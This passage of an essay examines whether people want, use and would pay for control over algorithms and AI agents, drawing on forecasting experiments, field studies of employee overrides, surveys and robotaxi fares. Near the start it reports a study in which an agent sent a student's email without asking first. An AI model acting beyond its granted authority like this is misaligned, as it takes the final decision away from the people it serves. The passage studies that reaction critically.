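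Students' demand for control was also quite specific. They wanted the agent to ask before sending the email, but their ratings of how much supervision it needed did not differ reliably between tasks. Among 64 students in an earlier screening survey, only 6 per cent preferred full delegation and 5 per cent preferred full manual control. A single pause before sending would have met the main objection to the email task, much as a small adjustment was enough for many people in the forecasting experiments. Unlike a 2-percentile adjustment, though, the pause would have let the student stop the action entirely.

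Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students felt regret because the agent exceeded its authority, not because it made errors. Their evidence is weaker than the students' strong reactions suggest. The email task also received the lowest rating for success, so the quality of the output may have contributed to the regret. Students may just as well have rated the task lower because the agent sent the email without asking. The study included 20 students from one department, nearly all new to agents, so it provides better evidence that the reaction occurs than of how common it is.

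It is also unclear what authority means here, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a safeguard should have held it until a person had reviewed the text. The researchers interpret this as a wish to keep the final say, but the student gave a more practical reason, that there might have been some context to include or leave out. As with the bakery manager's festival, a person may know something the algorithm doesn't.

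Someone who only wanted to prevent errors would also ask for approval mainly before irreversible actions, because she couldn't correct those afterwards. An agent that showed a draft and waited would have satisfied a student who feared a mistake, one who wanted to add context and one who wanted the last word. Designers can meet the demand for approval without knowing which reason lies behind it.

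## Does human adjustment improve the results?

A company that lets customers adjust an algorithm has a better product to sell if their adjustments improve the results. If the adjustments make the results worse, customers may accept that in exchange for control, or the company may have to charge less to keep them.

In the 2016 experiments, letting people adjust the model reduced average errors because fewer people relied on their own forecasts, even though free adjustment made the model's forecasts worse. But that gain depends on some people refusing to use an algorithm they couldn't adjust. For a customer who would use the algorithm anyway, adjustment helps only if her changes make the forecasts more accurate.

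### Checking a model with the model's own facts

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same student forecasting task to test how adjustment affects uptake and accuracy. A "human in the loop" is a person who can check and change an automated decision before it takes effect. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose whether to receive recommendations from the statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers picked recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles. 108 participants had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the other 184 could change them as much as they liked.

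People who could not change the algorithm's recommendations chose to use it 66 per cent of the time. Being able to change them raised this by 7 percentage points, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People who could make changes were still more confident in the forecasts they submitted, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41 for those who could not.

The loss of accuracy is only about 3 per cent. Greater use of the algorithm did not offset this loss, because the algorithm was no more accurate than the person it replaced. The experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost through adjustment, but not the accuracy gained when people give up their own forecasts for better ones.

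Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions often assume that a person will catch the worst mistakes. In this experiment, people were slightly worse at correcting large errors than smaller ones. They changed 60 per cent of the recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64 per cent of the others. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake.

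But the participants saw only the nine facts that the model used. A student who did far better than her record suggested looked the same on paper as one who did not, so participants could not tell which forecasts were badly wrong. They could beat the model only by using the same facts better than it did, which most people can't do.

Bad advice can also impair the judgement of the person who is supposed to check it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. They received this support either before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements, and so did the timing of the support. Someone who reads the algorithm's answer before forming her own opinion may not provide an independent check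 on it.

### Can people tell a good algorithm from a bad one?

Customers who can adjust an algorithm might at least protect themselves from a poor one by ignoring it. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a graph of the previous year. The students made their own forecasts, saw an algorithm's, and submitted final ones. Some had a good algorithm, with an advertised average error of 4.9 per cent, and others had a bad one, with an error of 18.4 per cent. Some students first practised on ten shares and learned how accurate they had been.

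The table shows the average weight students gave the algorithm's advice when they could submit any number, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

| What students had seen | Weight on the good algorithm | Weight on the bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice results | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Their own practice results | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Their own and the algorithm's practice results | 0.48 | 0.17 |

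Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway towards the algorithm's, whether the algorithm was good or bad. They knew its advertised error but not their own, so they couldn't tell whether the bad algorithm's 18.4 per cent error was worse than theirs. On average, they thought their own forecasts were slightly less accurate than the bad algorithm's. After practice, they learned that their own error was about 8 per cent, and they relied much less on the bad algorithm.

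Students still relied too much on the bad algorithm. In one version of the task, they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. Among those who had seen only their own practice results, error rose from 6.6 to 7.8 per cent after they saw the bad algorithm's forecasts, and fell from 6.8 to 6.1 per cent after they saw the good algorithm's. The bad algorithm also made students' forecasts worse when they could adjust its forecasts freely.

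Publishing an algorithm's accuracy therefore helps customers much less if they don't know how well they would do alone. A novice who buys a poor forecasting tool may follow about half of its bad advice even though she feels free to reject it. She might eventually learn to ignore it if she got feedback, which the students didn't get during the main task. Tse and colleagues also point out that the advice was free, and that people might refuse to pay for a poor algorithm.

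### When employees override the system

Many companies let employees override automated recommendations because employees may know something the system doesn't. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this practice at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so the system probably has less to learn from and the merchant's knowledge of the market matters more.

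A field experiment at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines suggests that limiting overrides can make them more useful. The company's system recommended how much of each product to stock. Of 553 workers, some could not override it, some could do so freely, and some could reduce the recommended amount for at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95 per cent but cut sales by 1.19 per cent. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28 per cent without harming sales, because workers chose more carefully which recommendations to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and, as with the car parts, for products whose sales were growing.

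The limit here was on the number of changes, whereas most of the forecasting experiments limited the size of changes. A limit on number still lets workers make a large change when they have special information, as the bakery manager did about her festival.

The fashion retailer Zalando has tried selecting overrides by their expected quality. Its algorithm sets discounts, and managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can replace them with larger ones. The managers may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it, and they may distrust the algorithm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company, where three of the four researchers worked.

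The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only the overrides that a formula predicted would do badly, based on a comparison of the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides increased profits. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides. Revenue fell, and profits did not change detectably. Overrides that the formula predicted would do well had increased profits, so blocking all overrides also removed useful ones.

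Huelden and colleagues suggest that companies could keep the promising overrides and block the rest. This might well make more money than either a locked algorithm or free adjustment. But companies would use an algorithm to determine which overrides to allow, so employees would not be in charge even if their adjustments were profitable.

### Mistakes, favours and pressure

People also override algorithms for reasons other than having better information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Half of workers stayed in these jobs no more than 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer than those hired before.

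Managers often hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, they made 22 per cent of the maximum number of such exceptions possible with the same applicants. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed about 6 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

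To check whether those managers had weak green applicants that month, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Green applicants passed over in favour of a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one had. For those passed over in favour of a yellow one, the difference was only 4 per cent and too imprecise to rely on. The researchers also found no sign that the exceptions were more productive while they stayed.

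The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be more valuable in hiring for complex jobs.

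Judges deciding on bail do even worse, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025). Ninety per cent of them performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An average across all judges doesn't show the 10 per cent who did not, so a court that wants better decisions might check which judges override the algorithm as well as how often they do it.

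Sometimes people understand what the algorithm is for but want something else. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when the managers gave in to pressure from others. In an example from FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, only 7 per cent of managers' overrides for the company's own stores were downward, compared with 37 per cent for independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less. The independent stores missed out on products that would probably have sold.

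UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommended performance ratings. The managers protected their relationships with colleagues, which brought back the bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

Customers who adjust an algorithm for their own use have different incentives from employees. A woman who changes her own investment plan pays for any mistake herself and has no subordinate to please. Field studies of employees may therefore overstate the harm consumers would do by adjusting, at least where that harm comes from conflicting interests. The studies may also understate it, because most customers have less experience than a professional merchant.

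Two recent field experiments produced results more favourable to human judgement. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers had been assigning cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with an algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts. Supporting analysts with suggested completion dates, without replacing anyone, increased the share by about 4 points.

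In the other experiment, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and humans together. The results went against the concern that humans would override the AI inefficiently. Neither experiment shows that people usually improve on algorithms, but both are reasons not to assume that the car-parts result applies generally.

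### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is close to a test of letting people adjust an algorithm.

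The researchers compared each human-AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which has much the same scale as Cohen's d. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Average effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | 0.19 |
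| People better than the AI when alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

Combining people and AI did worse, on average, than using the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decisions and apparently better on creative tasks. The creative gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person making an image or a document can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks both do the whole job and then disagree. Rewriting a chatbot's draft is closer to the creative tasks, and approving an agent's choice of flight is closer to the decision tasks.

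The relative skill of people and the AI made the largest difference. In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds. An AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

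The hotel reviewers could easily have thought their participation was worthwhile, since they did 14 points better with the AI than without it. Across all the experiments, people with AI did much better than people alone (0.64), and the improvement was large even when the AI would have done better still by itself (0.74). A customer in this position sees her results improve after she starts using an adjustable product, but she doesn't see the even better results she would have got by leaving it alone, so she may never notice that her adjustments reduce the improvement.

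Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so the average should not be read as an estimate for current systems. The experiments also don't show what practised users can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

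The average effect was 0.12 when people received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only if people can find out whether the AI was right. But the estimates are uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues also didn't test newer models. Their work suggests that people could do better with AI than they did in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't show how much better they would do with an AI that far outperforms them.

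The pattern by relative skill is a better guide to current models than the overall average. If it still holds, human involvement will tend to go from helping to hurting on each task where AI overtakes people. A person can still improve on a system that is better on average if she can recognise the cases it gets wrong. But as the system improves, those cases become rarer, and she has to find them among many more that she should leave alone.

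### When adjustment is worth having

Adjustment helps most when people know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, as merchants did about growing products. People also have to know which answers their information affects. The vending-machine workers got better at this when they had to ration their changes. Practice and prompt feedback probably help people judge when to trust themselves. They also have to want the same result as whoever pays for the algorithm, or they may use what they know to serve someone else.

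A company can reduce most of these problems by limiting overrides, showing people how their past changes turned out, and paying them for good results. The person's advantage in information is harder to preserve. A system with access to the news, customers' messages and the local events calendar may have information about the street festival before the bakery manager does.

Companies can also make human discretion less valuable by using their existing data better. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a firm whose sales staff could vary prices locally. The firm could have earned up to 27 per cent more profit than it did with local discretion if it had set finely tailored prices centrally, using the same information it used for its list prices. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result, but it suggests that some of what looks like local knowledge only makes up for a crude central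 system.

The human advantage may last longer where conditions keep changing. Every new product starts without a sales history, so merchants may have useful knowledge to add each time, although a better system could learn more from similar products. People may also deliberately withhold information from an AI, or learn things in conversations that nobody records.

A customer also knows what she wants, though sometimes she hasn't decided yet. If an agent picks the cheapest flight and she changes it to spend an afternoon in Lisbon on the way, the new booking costs more and arrives later, but she hasn't made the result worse. The forecasting experiments couldn't include this kind of adjustment because each forecast about a student or share had one right answer. An AI that knows her well may often guess her preferences correctly, but it can still be wrong about a choice she hasn't made yet, even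 if it becomes more accurate about everything else.

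## Will people pay to keep control?

A traveller who changes her flight to spend an afternoon in Lisbon has a good reason to want the final say over her bookings. This matters to a company only if she will pay more for an agent that gives her that control, accept a worse agent to get it, or at least choose that agent over a rival's. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they want without charging them for it, but a few experiments make people choose between control and something else they value, such as a higher return on an investment.

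### What people say they want

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. About six in ten wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had, and 21 per cent were unsure. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, but nearly three-quarters would let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks.

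People who say they want "more control" over AI could mean several things. One man may want an off switch for the assistant on his phone, which a company could sell him. A woman may want her bank to stop screening loan applications with AI. Because the bank buys that software, a company has nothing to sell her, and her wish is more likely to lead to a law than to a product.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much human involvement they wanted in each task on a five-point scale, from AI doing the task alone to AI needing continuous human involvement. In 47 of the occupations, the most common choice was the middle of the scale, which Shao and colleagues call an equal partnership. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than a panel of AI experts thought necessary,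 and the two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent.

But the survey question was "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who answered "considerable" may have wanted to stay involved, or may have doubted that the AI could manage alone. The gap between workers and experts could be a disagreement about how good AI is. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task if it could do all of it, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1 per cent of tasks.

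Workers' spoken comments also suggest that distrust is more common than a wish to keep control. When describing how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent of participants expressed worry or another negative feeling. Of these, 45 per cent (about 13 per cent of all participants) doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 16 per cent (about 5 per cent of all participants) mentioned its lack of human qualities, a category that includes losing creative control and losing a say in decisions. Both figures are probably too low, since nobody asked participants directly about either concern. In most jobs the employer buys the software, so workers' wish to stay involved affects sales only if the employer shares it or has trouble keeping staff when it is ignored.

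### What the price questions measured

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed consumers about AI agents between April and July 2026. Respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Unlike Pew, the researchers also asked what respondents would pay for an automated version, both as a one-off service and as a monthly subscription.

| Area of life | Average automation wanted (0 to 4) | Median one-off payment | Median monthly payment |
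|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

Across all the tasks, only 16 per cent of answers were for no automation and 15 per cent for complete automation. Mental health was the exception, with 32 per cent of answers for no automation.

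People most wanted automation in some areas but would pay most for it in others. Travel ranked first for automation, but the median respondent would pay only $5 to automate it, while work ranked sixth and had a median of $15. People seem willing to pay more when they expect to save more money. Among those willing to pay something, each extra point of expected savings on a five-point scale was associated with a one-off payment about 17 per cent higher. Nearly three in ten answers were zero, and the highest was $200,000, which shows that some people's answers are barely constrained when the payment is hypothetical.

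These figures don't show how much people would pay for control, because the researchers didn't specify whether the "automated version of this task" would ask before acting. To measure that, they would have needed two figures from each person, one for an agent that waits for approval and one for an agent that doesn't.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people to describe in writing how an AI should do the task. In 8.8 per cent of the usable answers, people explicitly said, unprompted, that the user should keep review, approval, choice, override or the final decision. This is much lower than the quarter of answers that combined help with autonomous work. More people would probably choose approval if a form offered it, because people rarely list everything they expect from a product. But the result suggests that most people don't first think of having the final say when they imagine using an agent.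 The respondents knew AI well and mostly liked it, and only those who wanted at least some automation saw the question.

### Would people let an agent spend their money?

Two sources appear to disagree about whether consumers would let AI buy things for them. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026), 69 per cent of more than 2,000 US consumers would allow AI to buy something for them without their approving the individual purchase. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, says in *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* that many consumers are happy for an agent to recommend products, and some for it to fill a shopping cart, but that the vast majority would not let it make the payment.

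The difference may come mostly from the question asked. Someone who would let an agent reorder only dishwasher tablets belongs in the 69 per cent, but also fits Forrester's description of the few who accept autonomous payments, mainly for routine or cheap items or under strict preset rules. A $20 limit on household goods would spare him trivial decisions and let him keep control of the important ones. If many people are like him, there will be little demand for approving every purchase but perhaps strong demand for spending limits.

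Forrester also reports that consumers expect the AI platform to take responsibility when an agent makes a mistake with a purchase, but are not confident that anyone will protect them. A company could respond by adding an approval button or promising a refund. A customer who worries only about losing money would be just as satisfied with the refund, and she would not have to check anything.

### Control against other features

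People can easily overstate the importance of control when asked about it on its own, because they don't have to give up anything to get it. Researchers can reduce this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between versions of a product that differ in several features. The choices show how much each feature raises the chance that someone picks a version.

Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, used both methods in research for SAP, a business software company. They first asked 22 software professionals from several industries to rank eight design principles for AI agents. Human control came first, and 65 per cent put it in their top three, compared with 40 per cent for transparency. They then asked 107 people with experience of AI at work to pick the screen they preferred from pairs of prototypes for an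 agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks.

| Feature added to the screen | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of the agent's status, next steps, reasoning and data | 37.8 | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| Warning on recommendations in which the agent has low confidence | 22.5 | 15.9 to 28.2 |
| Button to stop or pause the agent | 5.1 | 0.0 to 10.1 |

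Paimann and colleagues treat all three features as aspects of human control, but only the button lets the user change what the agent does. The other two give her information that can help her decide when to step in. The button had by far the smallest effect, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several features.

The result is a reason not to rely on rankings, but it doesn't show that business users care little about control. The experiment did not test having a person confirm critical decisions, which 95 per cent endorsed in the ranking exercise. The value of a stop button is also hard to appreciate on a prototype screen, when the agent isn't doing anything alarming, and users might value it more if they saw an agent send the wrong trucks to Hamburg.

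The experiment also had no prices. If it had, the researchers could have converted each effect into money:

value of a feature = points the feature adds ÷ points lost for each extra dollar charged

If each extra dollar a month lowered the chance of choosing a version by 2 percentage points, the stop button would be worth about $2.50 a month and the detailed account about $19. Adding a price to such a study takes almost no extra work and would give a company a first estimate of whether control is worth building.

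### Giving up returns for the final say

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, came closer to pricing control by making people weigh it against higher expected returns. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each adviser either made a recommendation that the participant could reject or invested the money automatically, and each had an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent.

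In the second experiment, 210 people received a real £1 to invest. If their chosen adviser offered them the final say, they could press one button to buy or another to withdraw. In the third, people imagined a dating service in which an expert or an algorithm picked their date with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. The table shows how much each advantage shifted preferences towards the adviser that offered it.

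| Experiment | Shift for better results: algorithm, expert | Shift for the final say: algorithm, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4, 2.1 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0, 1.9 | No detectable shift |
| Imagined dating | 1.3, 1.2 | 1.7, 1.7 |

For investments, Schaap and colleagues conclude that control had a modest effect when the choice was imaginary and was unimportant when the money was real. The first part of that conclusion depends heavily on comparing the effect of control with the effect of raising the return from 3 to 21 per cent, a difference so large that almost any other effect would look modest. If preferences rise steadily with the return, the figures imply that the final say was worth about 4 percentage points of return with the algorithm and 6 with the expert, or £400 to £600 on an investment of £10,000. This is a rough calculation from imaginary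 choices, but even 4 per cent would be a lot for a fund to charge for a veto.

The real-money result is also less conclusive than it seems. The published statistics do not rule out that giving the algorithm the final say had as large an effect as it did in the imaginary version. The better return was worth only 18 pence more, and the final say applied to a single trade lasting about a minute, which few participants can have had an opinion about. People who would give up a veto over that trade for a few pence might want much more money to give up a veto over their pension.

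In the dating experiment, having the final say mattered more to people than a rise in accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent. When only one of the two advisers let them have it, they strongly preferred that adviser, whether it was the algorithm or the human. This fits the earlier finding that people want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. The preference also makes practical sense, because a person knows things about whom she would like to meet that no matchmaker can measure, an advantage she lacks when predicting how a share price will move in the next minute.

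How much people value control therefore seems to depend on whose judgement defines a good result. Companies should find it easiest to charge for control over holidays, homes and personal messages, and hardest where customers agree on the goal and mainly want more of it. But companies cannot always charge extra for control that customers value highly. Nobody would join a dating service that didn't let them turn down a match, so no dating service can charge extra for that option.

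### Paying for a human adviser

Some investment companies sell both a fully automated service, which chooses and manages a portfolio by formula, and a more expensive hybrid service that includes a human adviser. This may seem to be a market test of whether people will pay to keep control, since clients who choose the hybrid service are clearly willing to pay more for human involvement.

However, these clients are paying for another person's involvement, which doesn't necessarily give them more control. A client who lets an adviser make every decision has less control than one who uses a fully automated service that asks for her consent before each trade. She may be paying the adviser for an explanation, reassurance when the market falls, or somebody to blame. A company could therefore make a lot of money from hybrid advice while its clients made fewer and fewer decisions.

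The experiments by Schaap and colleagues separate the wish for a human adviser from the wish for the final say, because they varied the two independently. Neither investment experiment found a clear overall preference for the human adviser. In the one with imaginary investments, people leaned slightly towards the human when both advisers offered the same return. Wheeler and colleagues found more support for human involvement. People's trust in a team of a human and an AI averaged 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for an AI agent alone. But people were not told that the human in the team would be the customer, and they trusted a human worker alone just as much.

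### What robotaxi fares can show

Robotaxis offer evidence from real purchases, because passengers in some cities can choose between a car driven by software and one driven by a person. In January, Obi (2026), a company that compares ride prices, published an analysis of San Francisco Bay Area fares. The averages below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

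| Service | Who drives | Average fare in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Software, with a human safety driver in the car | $8.17 |
| Lyft | A person | $15.47 |
| Uber | A person | $17.47 |
| Waymo | Software, with nobody at the wheel | $19.69 |

Waymo's average fare was 13 per cent above Uber's and 27 per cent above Lyft's. Some passengers were evidently willing to pay extra to ride without a driver, perhaps because they liked the privacy or the way the car drove. If most passengers distrusted driverless cars, Waymo would presumably have had to charge less than Uber and Lyft to attract them. The premium may be smaller than it looks, since a tip of $2.22 would bring the average Uber ride up to Waymo's fare. It also shrank between June 2025 and the new analysis, as Waymo's prices fell and Uber's and Lyft's rose.

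Tesla's low fare isn't evidence of the opposite. Axios says the rides were probably subsidised, and passengers waited longer for them, most likely because Tesla had fewer cars. The rides also had a human safety driver, so they are even weaker evidence of what people think of riding with software alone.

Fares are also an incomplete measure of demand. They show what a company charged, but not how many people took the ride, how many compared prices first, or how many would never get into a driverless car. A company with few cars can charge a premium to a small group of enthusiasts even if most of the city avoids its cars.

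Even complete figures on demand for Uber and Waymo would provide little evidence about the wish for control, because the passenger drives in neither car. Someone who chooses Uber over Waymo may distrust machines, but she still lets a stranger drive, so her choice hardly shows that she wants to decide for herself. The same is true of a traveller who prefers a human travel agent to an automated one but would let either one make the decisions.

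*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, about how independently an in-car AI agent should handle various functions. They generally preferred an agent that makes suggestions or needs approval before it acts. They allowed it the most freedom with weather updates and interior lighting, and less with navigation, temperature and seat position. Preferences varied widely for every function, so a car maker might do better to let each driver set the level of independence than to look for one that suits everybody. But this survey also measured only stated preferences, and participants did not have to pay for the control they wanted.

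### Why wishes and purchases differ

A survey about control draws people's attention to it, but someone buying an agent is thinking about whether it works, what it costs and whether it connects to her calendar, and she may never open the page with the approval settings. In the SAP study, software professionals ranked control above transparency, but transparency had far more influence on the people who chose between screens. These were different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if control matters less when other features compete with it.

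People also want some things they can't buy. A respondent who wants less AI in her bank's decisions can't get that by choosing a different app. She may vote for a rule that requires human review of loan refusals and, without contradicting herself, use the most autonomous shopping agent available.

Sales can also understate how much people want control. If every agent on the market asks for approval, nobody pays extra for it, however much they value it. If no agent does, people who insist on it don't buy one, which looks like a lack of interest in agents. Laboratory participants gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep a decision, which suggests that some of the demand is real. But unlike customers in most cases, those participants could see exactly what they were buying.

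### A clean test

A company could settle much of this by selling the same AI with and without control. Suppose it offers a travel-booking agent in two versions. One completes each booking by itself, and the other shows the booking and waits for the customer to approve or change it. Both use the same model, search at the same speed and cover the same hotels. The company offers each customer the approval version at a randomly chosen price, either the same as the automatic version, $2 a month more or $5 more. The share who choose it at each price directly measures demand for control. The company should also offer some customers the approval version at a discount, because people who find approval requests a nuisance might pay to avoid them.

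Other customers should see only one of the two versions, because people notice a difference more when products are side by side and because the company needs to know how many would refuse an agent that never asks. That number could matter more than any premium. In the forecasting experiments, about half of participants would use a locked algorithm, and about a quarter more would use one only if they could adjust it. If the same shares applied to 100 potential customers at $10 a month, the locked agent would bring in $500 a month and the adjustable one $750. Control would then be worth up to $250 a month to the company, even if no existing customer would pay more for it.

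The test still wouldn't show why customers chose as they did, so the company could add a third version that books without asking but refunds any booking the customer regrets. Customers who want to approve bookings only because they fear an expensive mistake should be happy with the refund. The market argument depends on the customers who would still pay to be asked, because they want something that neither a guarantee nor a more accurate agent can give them.

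The test would also have to run for several months. When the customer first subscribes, she knows the price of the approval version but not how much of her time it will take, because she doesn't yet know how often it will interrupt her. Her choice at renewal, after a hundred approval requests, is a better measure of what control is worth to her than her choice on the first day.

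## Does the wish for control fade with experience?

A customer who has answered a hundred approval requests has seen how often the agent was right and how tedious it is to check, and she may have seen it get something badly wrong. If she wanted control because the agent was unfamiliar or unreliable, she should want it less as she gets used to the agent and the agent improves. But if seeing errors puts people off, as in the 2015 experiments, each visible failure should renew her wish for control, even if the agent performs well between failures.

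People can also stop using control while still wanting it. Someone may rarely correct an algorithm but still refuse to buy one that she couldn't correct. Most of the evidence, in the laboratory and outside it, is about how much people use their control, so it only partly shows whether they still want it.

### Forty rounds of share prices

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Students could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an algorithm, which they knew was right 70 per cent of the time. They earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. The rises and falls had no pattern, so guesses based on the price chart would be right about half the time. After each round, students saw what the price had done, what they had earned so far and what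 they would have earned by always delegating.

At that success rate, the computer would be wrong in about 12 of the 40 rounds. Students still delegated twice as often by the end, although almost all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. If every failure had put them off, they should have delegated less as the failures accumulated.

| Rounds | Share of decisions delegated to the algorithm |
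|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 16–20 | 49% |
| 21–25 | 51% |
| 26–30 | 52% |
| 31–35 | 50% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

Between the first five rounds and the last five, 79 students increased their use of the computer, 17 reduced it and 47 did not change. The Mannheim investors also chose their algorithm more often over time, after an early dip. People seem to need more rounds than the 2015 participants got before they can learn from the record of a good forecaster that is often wrong. The screen also showed the Ostfalia students what delegating would have earned, so they did not have to make the comparison themselves.

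The levelling off is harder to explain. In the second half of the experiment, students still kept about half of the decisions for themselves, even though they could see what this cost them. Guessing earned 25 cents on average and delegating earned 35, so a student who kept guessing gave up 29 per cent of her expected earnings. That is about twice the top of the range that Owens and colleagues found people would give up to keep control of a bet. Filiz and colleagues think overconfidence accounts for only part of the aversion, because some aversion remained after students had learned how well they did alone. Some students may have found guessing more fun than pressing "delegate" 40 times, even though each guess cost them 10 cents on average.

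The researchers describe the hold-outs as just under half of the students, but that figure is a share of decisions and could equally come from many students who each delegated about half the time. No group played without feedback, and nobody could adjust the computer's predictions. So the experiment shows that people become more willing to delegate to an algorithm with practice, but leaves open whether they lose interest in adjusting one. In the 2016 experiments, people who had adjusted the model were more likely to choose the locked version afterwards, but they had also received feedback on their own forecasting.

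### After one bad forecast

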